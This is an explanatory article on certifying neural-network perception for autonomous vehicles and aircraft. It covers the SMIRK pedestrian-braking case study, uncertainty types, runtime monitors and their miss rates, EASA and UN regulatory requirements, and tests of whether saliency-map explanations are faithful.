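# Self-reported uncertainty and verification in the safety certification of autonomous perception

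## Autonomous perception and how it is certified

Autonomous perception is the use of software, now mostly neural networks, to turn the output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into statements about a machine's surroundings, such as where the lane ends, whether a person is standing at the kerb, or how far away the runway is. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems and drones depend on it. Before such a machine goes into service, a regulator or independent assessor usually has to accept that it is safe enough. The methods for deciding this were developed for software that engineers write line by line, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Many engineers and regulators therefore want the machine to provide evidence about its own reliability as it runs, in the form of a confidence number, an explanation or a warning. It is still unsettled how much certifiers can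 rely on such evidence.

### What a perception component does

An autonomous machine repeatedly senses, understands, decides and acts. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, their record of an April 2024 expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues describe how perception functions build an internal model of the surroundings and decision functions use it to plan. Even a good planner cannot account for a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

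A car might have one forward-facing camera and a neural network that processes each image and returns a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, meant to express how likely the output is to be correct. In the simplest case, the last step of the computation converts an internal value *a* into this score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−a), so a value of 1.6 becomes 0.83. The formula does not guarantee that 83 in 100 boxes with that score are correct. Scores that do match the proportion of correct boxes are called calibrated, and calibration can be established only by measurement.

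Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, describe perception formally. A perception task is a function T that assigns the true answer T(x) to every possible input x. The component is another function, C, which engineers hope comes close to T. A misperception is any input x for which C(x) differs from T(x). For pedestrians, however, nobody can write T down.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a publicly available system that closely matches this example. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians, released with the complete safety case for its perception component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, in very easy conditions, so its error rates are weak evidence of how it would perform on real roads. It is still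 useful because every step is open to inspection.

### How ordinary safety-critical software earns approval

Safety engineers begin with the whole vehicle. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) calls it a frequent misconception that a neural network can be made safe by itself, because safety is a property of the entire system. So engineers list and rate the hazards the car could cause, and give each safety goal an integrity level. In the automotive standard ISO 26262, these levels run from A (least rigour) to D (most). Engineers then break the goals down into requirements for ever smaller parts, and link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The worse the possible harm, the more rigour the assessor expects and the fewer failures they tolerate.

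The analysis of SMIRK found two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might instead brake hard for no reason ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. Borg and colleagues then required that the component miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of cases within 50 metres. They set a far tighter limit on false detections, which may occur in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

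In this tradition, failure rates make sense for hardware, where engineers can run many units for a long time and count the breakdowns. They mean little for bugs in conventional software, Aravantinos and Schlicht explain, because the same input in the same state always gives the same result, so an engineer who finds a bug can reproduce it and should fix it. Standards therefore prescribe a process for software instead of a failure rate. At level A, for instance, ISO 26262 highly recommends measuring whether the tests have executed every statement in the code, and at level D it recommends a much stricter measure of test coverage.

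A target for the whole vehicle can be an accident rate. Salay and colleagues quote two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. One is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The other is that one component, a detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template includes no step that derives the crash rate from the detector's accuracy. An error far from the car may be harmless, and a single bad frame rarely matters. Crashes result from a run of errors at the wrong moment, such as when the car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic.

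The same per-frame miss rate can produce very different chances of missing a pedestrian for half a second. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames, the SMIRK limit, and the camera delivers ten frames a second. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in five consecutive frames would be 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. If the cause persists, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, the chance is close to 7%. Borg and colleagues address part of this problem with a separate requirement on sequences of five images. Few detectors' headline accuracy figures would show how they perform on such sequences.

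### Why a learned network fits badly

The first obstacle is the specification. Burton and Herd (2023) write in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that a "pedestrian" is an emergent phenomenon when an image is treated as a grid of pixel values, since inspecting the values separately does not yield the concept. An engineer can require the car to stop for pedestrians but cannot translate that requirement into conditions on pixels for a programmer to implement.

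Examples have to serve as the specification. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million parameters, and no requirement corresponds to any single parameter. Borg and colleagues therefore traced their requirements to properties of the data, such as the range of distances and the mix of adults and children. The team trained the detector on three human figures from the simulator's catalogue and kept five others for testing, so for SMIRK a pedestrian is in effect whatever resembles those three figures.

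Engineers can use physics to work out what to test in hardware, and logic to work out what to test in conventional software. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, learned models lack any comparable theory of operation, which for now limits them to functions whose failure people are prepared to accept. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes the same problem from the user's side. Engineers have a fair idea where traditional sensors stop working, but mostly don't know where learned perception does.

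A network is still software, and the same image gives the same output. But if the pedestrian in the image shifts slightly, the output may change for reasons nobody can trace. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that such errors behave, for practical purposes, like random hardware faults. If they are right, counting failures makes sense again, with the major caveat that the count depends on which images the car encounters.

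Engineers control that condition, as far as they can, by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD covers only a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a car at no more than 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The argument does not cover anything else. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a system and the data it meets in use. Driving at dusk, outside the ODD, would produce such a shift. A change in pedestrians' clothing, such as a new style of raincoat, might also produce one, even while the car stays within its ODD as written.

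In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply but need additional methods wherever machine learning handles perception or decisions.

### Noise, ignorance and the assessor's doubt

"Uncertainty" means several things in this field, and a certifier who confuses them will assume a confidence score covers more than it does. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the scene and the sensor. A child 80 metres away may occupy a handful of pixels, and a parked van may hide half of her, so the image lacks information that more training would not supply. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A model trained only on images of people on their feet may do poorly on a clearly visible person kneeling to change a tyre, and better training data would help.

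Burton and Herd add a kind of uncertainty that sits outside the machine altogether. They call it assurance uncertainty: a lack of confidence in the completeness or validity of the safety argument itself. Their formal version compares two failure rates. Write f(i) = 1 if the network's output for input i violates the safety requirement, and 0 if it does not. The rate that matters on the road is

λ = Σ P(i) · f(i),

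where P(i) is the probability of meeting input i within the ODD. What a test provides is an average over n samples,

λ_test = (1/n) · Σ f(j),

in which every sample counts equally. Nobody knows P for a city street, so nobody knows how far apart the two numbers are.

Suppose a hypothetical detector fails on 0.1% of daylight images and 5% of dusk images. If a tenth of the test set shows dusk and the rest shows daylight, the measured failure rate is 0.59%. For a winter commuter who drives at dusk 40% of the time, the same network fails on 2.06% of images, about three and a half times the measured rate. A larger test set with the same mix would reduce the statistical error around 0.59%, but it would also make the assessor more confident in a rate that is wrong for this driver.

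When Burton and Herd apply the idea to a pedestrian detector, their first entry is an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. One remedy they suggest is to drop the concept and require the car to detect all obstacles. They also doubt that anyone can firmly establish how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs works, since "unfamiliar" has no precise definition and the relevant events are rare. The score attached to a bounding box may reflect noise in the scene or gaps in the training, but it doesn't show whether the test set resembled real road conditions.

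### From score to fallback

A score improves safety only when something acts on it. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that safety engineers treat a fault as either present or absent, so a continuous score has to be compared with a threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers a warning and then a fallback, in which a human takes over or the machine slows, stops or switches to a simpler function.

In SMIRK, when the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision (about 78 metres away at top speed), the system sends the camera image to the detector, which reports a pedestrian if the score reaches 0.448. Borg and colleagues chose that threshold because it kept false detections on their development data down to the required 0.1% of images, not because they judged a pedestrian to be probable at that score.

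If the detector reports a pedestrian, a runtime monitor checks the image. A runtime monitor watches a component in operation and raises a warning when the output appears unsafe to use. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images well only if they resemble its training data, so a large reconstruction error marks the input as unfamiliar. The system then applies a few hand-written rules, such as rejecting a pedestrian detected in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes with full force. If the monitor raises a warning, the car does not brake automatically, and any braking is left to the driver.

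Two numbers describe such a monitor. Its miss rate is the share of actual failures for which it gives no warning, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs for which it warns all the same. Both differ from the detector's own errors, overlooked pedestrians and false detections. Borg and colleagues' independent test, on images within 80 metres, allows a calculation of each:

| Images within 80 m | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
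|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Overlooked pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The monitor accepted 23 of 330 false detections, a miss rate of 7%. It also rejected 2,762 correct detections, a false alarm rate of 1.8%. The monitor runs only after the detector reports a pedestrian, so it cannot warn about the 210 pedestrians the detector overlooked. If those count as failures too, as they surely would for a certifier, the monitor missed 233 of 540 failures, or 43%.

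The false alarms have a price as well, because in this design each one cancels a correct detection. All 2,762 concerned pedestrians within 50 metres, where the share of overlooked pedestrians rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. SMIRK still passed, since its limit was 7%, and without the monitor it would have failed the limit on false detections. So the component needed the monitor to meet its requirements, and the monitor made overlooking a nearby pedestrian some eighteen times more common. (About half of the original false detections were real children with a badly fitting box, for whom braking would have been right, so the benefit was smaller than the table suggests.)

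Other designs fill the monitor's role differently. Conventional monitors check rules that experts derive from a safety analysis, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that rules about a network's internal values mean little for system safety. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) pair the network with a simpler monitor whose behaviour engineers can verify, and they name the limited performance of such monitors as the main bottleneck. Miao and colleagues correct the perception output instead of only flagging it, and their correction kept 73% of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation safe. A certifier who has to check a failure rate needs a probability, but according to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors report only whether the system has violated a constraint.

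Certifiers ask three questions about this chain: whether the system can explain its output, whether it can detect its own errors, and whether anyone can prove anything about it. The seminar participants wanted explainability among the priorities for safety metrics but reached no consensus on the minimum an explanation must provide. SMIRK's networks provide no explanations, yet its safety case still claims sufficient evidence. SMIRK detects 93% or 57% of its own errors, depending on which errors one counts. The seminar participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely ever to become feasible, but they were more hopeful about proofs for the planners, monitors and safety wrappers around the networks.

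## What laws and standards require a system to explain and report

Rule-makers use the word "explainability" for demands that have little in common. For example, when a camera system that guides a pilot to a runway advises breaking off the landing, the pilot may want to know why. The engineers who trained the network and the authority that has to approve it want to know which image features drive its output. Everyone involved also wants to know whether the position on the display is reliable right now.

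The pilot who asks "why" wants user explanation, while the engineers and the authority want assessor explanation. The last demand is for self-assessment, meaning any signal a system produces at run time about how reliable its own output is, such as a confidence score or a warning that the machine has left its ODD. A system can have one of these three without the others. For example, SMIRK, the simulated braking system, has an autoencoder for self-assessment but provides neither kind of explanation.

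The documents also differ in legal force. Regulations are binding, but an aviation authority's detailed specifications are less so, because they describe what the authority will accept and a company may propose an equivalent way to comply. Industry standards are voluntary until a regulator, customer or court treats them as the measure of good practice.

### EASA's explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the EU, sets out all three demands in unusual detail in its concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications (Issue 02, March 2024). A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system takes some actions itself under human oversight, and a Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention. Nineteen objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19, list what the applicant (the company seeking approval) is to provide.

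EXP-01 to EXP-03 concern explanations for assessors. The applicant has to identify who needs explanations apart from the end user, what they need them for, and which methods will supply them. EASA expects the explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, reveal residual bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviours. For image networks, it mentions saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, but it calls this material illustrative. The objectives contain no test of whether an explanation is good enough. EASA also puts testing first, because it considers explainability "impractical" without confidence that the network performs as intended.

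EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover explanations for the end user. Explanations must be given "in a clear and unambiguous form", at a suitable moment and level of detail, and must allow the user to judge whether a decision is appropriate. EXP-17 adds that the applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests how an applicant might meet the requirements for clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not validity, even though a clear explanation that misdescribes the network could be worse than none.

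EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations to the end user in time-critical situations. It also doesn't require end-user explanations for a fully autonomous machine, because there is no end user. Explanations for assessors remain necessary at every level.

The demand for self-assessment is in these objectives:

- EXP-04 requires the system to provide "an indication of the level of confidence" in what its AI/ML constituent produces. The constituent is the part of the system that contains the learned model. The applicant may base the indication on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty.
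- EXP-05 requires the system to monitor that "its inputs are within the specified ODD boundaries", in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06 requires it to monitor that "its outputs are within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries".
- EXP-07 requires it to monitor that the outputs stay "within the specified operational level of confidence".
- EXP-19 requires that end users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time "to take appropriate corrective action".

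A monitor can easily compare a single altitude or brightness reading with a permitted range. Checking the distribution of inputs is harder because it takes a run of images. By the time a monitor can detect that dusk scenes have become more common than they were in the training data, the network has already processed them. Checking outputs under EXP-06 is harder still because the true answer isn't available on board. The monitor has to rely on a substitute, such as whether successive runway positions are consistent with the aircraft's own motion.

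The applicant sets the "specified" boundaries and acceptable level of confidence in EXP-05 to EXP-07. EXP-04 does not mention calibration, though elsewhere in the paper EASA calls it important for surrogate models, which replace slower physics simulations during design.

EXP-08 and EXP-09 require data recording, including the monitors' output. The records should allow investigators to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an incident, and an airborne system needs a memory that survives a crash. Engineers could use these records to count the failures that occurred without a warning, if some other instrument detected those failures, but none of the nineteen objectives requires this count.

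EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and says it is not definitive guidance. It can still bind an individual company through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the existing rules do not cover. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its early concept papers to certification projects in this way.

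### Turning guidance into aviation rules

EASA is now developing rules based on Issue 02 of the concept paper. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to drones and air traffic control. EASA plans to create a generic framework first, then make changes that connect it to the rules for each part of aviation.

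EASA published the generic framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA expects the package, whose specifications are labelled DS.AI, to maintain the current level of safety. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, so it has now closed.

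Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. The proposal may be late, since EASA (2026) listed only NPA 2025-07 and a new draft of the concept paper when it described its progress to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities for a conference in September. Until EASA completes that step, the generic specifications have no firm connection to the rules under which a company certifies an aircraft.

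Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that the first proposal would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them, and keep traceable records. The proposal also addresses uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended operating conditions. EASA would at least initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. Measurable indicators would improve on EXP-04, but the organisation would still define them.

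The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more transparency, and told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. Taken literally, that would exclude most camera-based perception, and EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that its assurance process may not make a neural network's inner workings sufficiently transparent. The pilots also worry that a system at the edge of its ODD may stop answering, or may invent an answer without disclosing that it did. This seems easier to address, because a good monitor could help even if the network stays opaque.

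The new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. The wider scope affects self-assessment because a warning has to trigger an automatic fallback when there may be no pilot to read it.

Meanwhile, the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint industry standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give a target of June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

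The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C. Aviation's letters run in the opposite direction from those of ISO 26262, with A the most demanding. Level C covers functions whose failure would have "major" effects, such as a much heavier workload for the crew. A network that lands an airliner by itself in fog would be too critical for the standard, as would many of the functions for which a certifier would most want a reliable warning.

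Human factors are also out of scope, which leaves explanations for users to other documents. The slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, as in the older tradition, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. These views are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its permitted error rate, but then a qualified model will still sometimes be wrong. SAE International and EUROCAE leave the permitted rate to requirements for the whole system.

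### What UN regulations require of cars

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, approve cars under regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations in Geneva. These regulations contain almost nothing on user explanation. Drivers get status displays and warnings, but no explanation of why the network drew a box where it did. The regulations do require assessor explanation in a broad sense, because the manufacturer must document the design and defend its safety argument to the authority in an audit, but it need not explain individual network outputs. The regulations cover self-assessment in far more detail than either kind of explanation.

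UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself along a motorway and the driver need not watch the road. The system must recognise all situations in which it has to hand control back to the driver, and the manufacturer declares the types of situation. The system must check itself for failures and confirm its own performance, for example by establishing that it has detected an object at its full declared range since the car started. It also needs a strategy for detecting weather that shortens that range and compensating by slowing down or handing control back.

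The regulation requires a system that operates at up to 60 km/h to detect what lies at least 46 metres ahead. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting its emergency stop routine, except in cases of severe failure or imminent danger. Neither figure limits how often the system may fail to notice that it needs help. Taken literally, "all situations" implies a miss rate of zero, which no manufacturer can demonstrate, so in practice an authority tests a selection of scenarios and relies on the audit for the rest.

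UN Regulation No. 171, in force since 2024, applies to systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. The manufacturer sets out the system's boundaries, and the system must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one. This duty is weaker because a boundary the system fails to detect produces no message, and the regulation relies on the driver to notice. Manufacturers must also monitor these systems after sale and report safety-critical occurrences to the authority.

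The UN has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that covers cars that need no driver, and its vehicle forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from the road. It also requires the system to recognise the limits of its ODD and respond to them. The EU has regulated fully automated vehicles since 2022 under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which includes a rare quantitative target. This is an indicative acceptance criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) for putting such vehicles on the market. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer has to work out what it implies for the detector and its monitor.

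### Voluntary standards

The standard ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, as when a working camera fails to register a pedestrian against a low sun. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and directs engineers to shrink the hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. One remedy they can choose is to have the system detect when it has reached a limit and hand over control. The company sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK with this standard in mind and chose the system's error limits themselves.

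ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the automotive safety standards to machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses for documents that have not been through the full process for an international standard. It covers the evidence engineers should gather about data, training and behaviour in operation, so the explanations it calls for are mainly for assessors. It leaves developers to set the acceptable error rates.

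UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and lists topics the case must cover, including what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). Its most relevant provision is the safety performance indicator, a metric with a threshold that the developer attaches to a claim. If a developer claims that the monitor catches nearly all missed pedestrians, an indicator could count those it fails to catch, and a count above the threshold would show that the claim no longer holds. This is close to a required miss rate, except that the developer chooses both the claim and the threshold.

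Two documents from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI are more general. Technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers how to evaluate explanations and their role in verifying and validating a system, so its intended users include regulators and auditors. The committee also opened a project on uncertainty quantification, TS 25223. A common method for stating uncertainty would make scores from different suppliers easier to compare, though a technical specification cannot require anyone to reach a particular score.

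### Approval before sale, or defects after it

The UN regulations work through type approval. A manufacturer presents a vehicle type to a national authority, which tests it, examines the documents and grants or refuses approval, and other countries in the scheme recognise the result. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before sale. If a car later proves to have a safety defect, the agency can investigate and order a recall. (The contrast is specific to road vehicles, since the US aviation authority certifies aircraft types before they enter service much as EASA does.)

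No U.S. federal safety standard specifies how a driving system must detect its own limits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore treats an inadequate warning as a possible defect, as in its investigation of how Tesla's driving software performs in glare, fog and dust. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance.

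Neither arrangement provides all the evidence needed to judge a failure warning. A type-approval authority can assess the system before anyone gets hurt, but only from the scenarios it tests and the documents it receives. A defect investigator has evidence from real roads, but mostly from crashes. If a monitor fails to warn on a thousand occasions and five of them end in a crash, crash reports can reveal only those five. Nobody can calculate the miss rate without also counting the other 995, when the driver happened to be attentive or the road empty.

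UN Regulation No. 171 and the draft on automated driving both require in-service monitoring, which is meant to help with this. It will help only if the reports include harmless failures, and those are the failures that a system without a good monitor is least likely to log.

### The EU AI Act

Articles 13 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, set requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used as a safety component in many regulated products.

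Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The instructions they receive must state the expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not require an explanation for each output.

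Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, and stop the system. A confidence score could support this oversight, but the article does not mention one. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which the Act does not quantify. The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions.

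Articles 13 to 15 of the Act do not apply directly to motor vehicles, some aviation products and other products on a separate list, because the legislators did not want to duplicate their existing approval systems. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts further rules under them. Articles 107 and 109 do this for motor vehicles. Article 108 does it for aviation, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act.

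The general calendar of the AI Act is therefore a poor guide for a car or aircraft manufacturer. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. According to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*, the Commission was still taking comments until 23 June 2026 on draft guidance about which systems count as high-risk, ahead of the obligations. For an aircraft, the completion date of EASA's two proposals and their provisions on confidence and monitoring matter more.

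### Whether any text sets a miss rate

The numbers in these texts measure other things:

| Text | Force | Required at run time | Nearest thing to a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, binding through special conditions | Confidence indication; monitoring of ODD and performance | None in EXP-01 to EXP-19 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding for approval | Requests to take over; self-checks; detection of reduced range | 46 m range at 60 km/h; 10 s before the emergency stop |
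| UN Regulation No. 171 | Binding for approval | Notice of the boundaries the system detects | Timing of alerts to inattentive drivers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for approval | Detection of ODD limits and failures | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for the vehicle |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Depends on the developer's safety argument | Thresholds the developer sets |
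| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Through sector law for cars and aircraft | No confidence score for individual outputs | Accuracy the provider declares |

None of these provisions limits the share of failures that may occur without a warning or the number of false alarms. A regulator can therefore require a monitor and approve it without deciding how good it must be.

In aviation, satellite navigation receivers that check their own position must warn the pilot when the error may be dangerously large. Equipment standards cap the probability of a missed warning at 0.001 and also limit false alerts. If faults that could cause such an error occur about 10⁻⁴ times per hour, dangerous errors without a warning occur roughly 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour, a figure that a certifier can use directly.

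The precedent is a good argument for thresholds. Without a threshold, two applicants can both satisfy EXP-04 with scores of very different quality, and the assessor has no common basis for rejecting the worse one. A capability requirement also gives a company little reason to improve a monitor that already exists. EASA accepts the underlying principle in a related field, the AI tools that aviation organisations use. It told the September conference that the more a safety activity relies on a tool's output that nobody has independently checked, the more rigorously the organisation should qualify the tool. A certifier likewise relies on a failure warning when counting it towards the safety of an aircraft.

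But satellite navigation is a favourable case, because the quantity is a position, so "dangerously wrong" can be defined in metres, and because the operators track satellite faults. For a pedestrian detector, the definition is disputable. Counting overlooked pedestrians as failures raised the miss rate of SMIRK's monitor from 7% to 43%, so the monitor would meet a legal limit of 10% only if the law did not count them.

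Measuring how often a monitor misses failures also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of a detector's failures, a tester needs about 300 independent failures, and the monitor must warn of every one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If the detector fails on one image in a thousand, the test takes about 300,000 independent images, and successive video frames of the same pedestrian are not independent. A limit of 0.1% would take about three million images. A better detector requires even more images because it fails less often. The result would still hold only for the mix of conditions in the test.

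A monitor could also meet a limit on the miss rate alone by warning all the time, which would make it useless. Any threshold therefore has to come with a limit on false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the fallback. Unnecessarily handing control to a pilot in cruise does little harm, whereas unnecessary braking on a motorway can kill people.

These objections count against setting one universal number. They are weaker against requiring manufacturers to declare their own figures and assessors to test them. UN Regulation No. 157 already does this for detection range. The manufacturer declares the range, the regulation sets a minimum, and the authority checks the claim. A manufacturer could likewise declare a miss rate and a false alarm rate for a stated definition of failure and a stated mix of conditions, and an assessor could test both on data the manufacturer had not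 seen. The assessor would still have to decide whether the declared rates were good enough for that vehicle, and would need to know how often the detector itself fails to do so.

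## What explanations of an output add to a safety case

An explanation of a perception output identifies what the output was based on, such as the pixels, features or training examples that led a network to draw a box. A confidence score expresses how likely the box is to be correct. Either can be accurate when the other is not. For example, a detector might label a coat on a railing as a pedestrian, and an explanation might highlight the coat's outline. If the network did rely on that outline, the explanation is correct even though the output is wrong.

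The opposite case is worse for a certifier because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the detector correctly boxes a woman at a zebra crossing, and a heat map highlights her head and shoulders, but the network relied mainly on the white stripes under her feet. The explanation is plausible but false, and the network may miss her on a street without a crossing. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the network relied on.

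### How engineers compute an explanation

The simplest saliency map uses gradients. For the woman at the crossing, the steps are:

1. The engineer picks the number to explain, such as the pedestrian score S for one box.
2. The computer runs the image through the network and stores every intermediate value.
3. It then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule to find ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel value xᵢ. This is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
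4. It colours each pixel by the size of its derivative.

If the derivative of the detection score is 0.02 for a pixel on a pedestrian's shoulder and 0.001 for one on the road, the shoulder pixel has twenty times the influence on the score. This comparison holds only for small changes. A feature that already contributes as much as it can has a gradient near zero, even if the detection would fail without it. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, which gives cleaner images. GradCAM stops at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

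Other methods need no access to the network's internals. D-RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how well the detector still finds the original box. Pixels that tend to be visible when the detection is strong get high values.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not which properties of those parts mattered. A bright patch on a torso could mean that the network responded to clothing, shape or posture. TCAV, a concept-based method, tests a property that the engineer names, such as "carries a backpack". She collects images with and without backpacks and finds the direction in an internal layer's values that separates the two groups. She then calculates the share of pedestrian images for which a small step in that direction raises the pedestrian score. The method can't identify concepts that the engineer hasn't chosen to test.

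Example-based explanations compare the input with other images. An engineer might retrieve the training images that produce the most similar internal values in the network. If an object wrongly detected as a pedestrian resembles a dozen training images of people in long coats, she has a possible cause to investigate. Some networks are built to classify each input by comparing it with a set of learned prototypes.

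### Testing whether a map reflects the network

People can't judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with two experiments that researchers still use. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change drastically. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout.

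In the second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for this network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out a bird after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, although the map's signed values no longer correlated with those of the original map.

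*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the images combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. So neither a pass nor a failure on one dataset can be assumed to hold for another.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three detectors and found that the results of the sanity checks depended more on the detector than on the method. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0, which lacks the type of unit where the method differs from plain gradients, and badly on the older Faster R-CNN. They judged the maps partly by eye and on only 15 images, so the ranking is tentative. An assessor should still ask for the check to be run on the network in the car.

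Passing a sanity check shows only that the map depends on the network. Researchers use a deletion test to check whether it highlights the right pixels. They remove pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks as most important, record the score at each step and calculate the area under the score curve. If the map is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better.

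Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied this test to one fixed pedestrian detector on two sets of driving video, PIE and JAAD. For D-RISE, the area correlated strongly with the strength of the detection itself, at 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD, because the area depends partly on the score at which the detection starts. A weak detection that starts at 0.2 and doesn't fall at all as pixels disappear has an average height of 0.2, while a strong one that starts at 0.8 and falls steadily to zero averages 0.4. Since a lower area counts as better, the map for the weak detection gets the better result even though it is useless.

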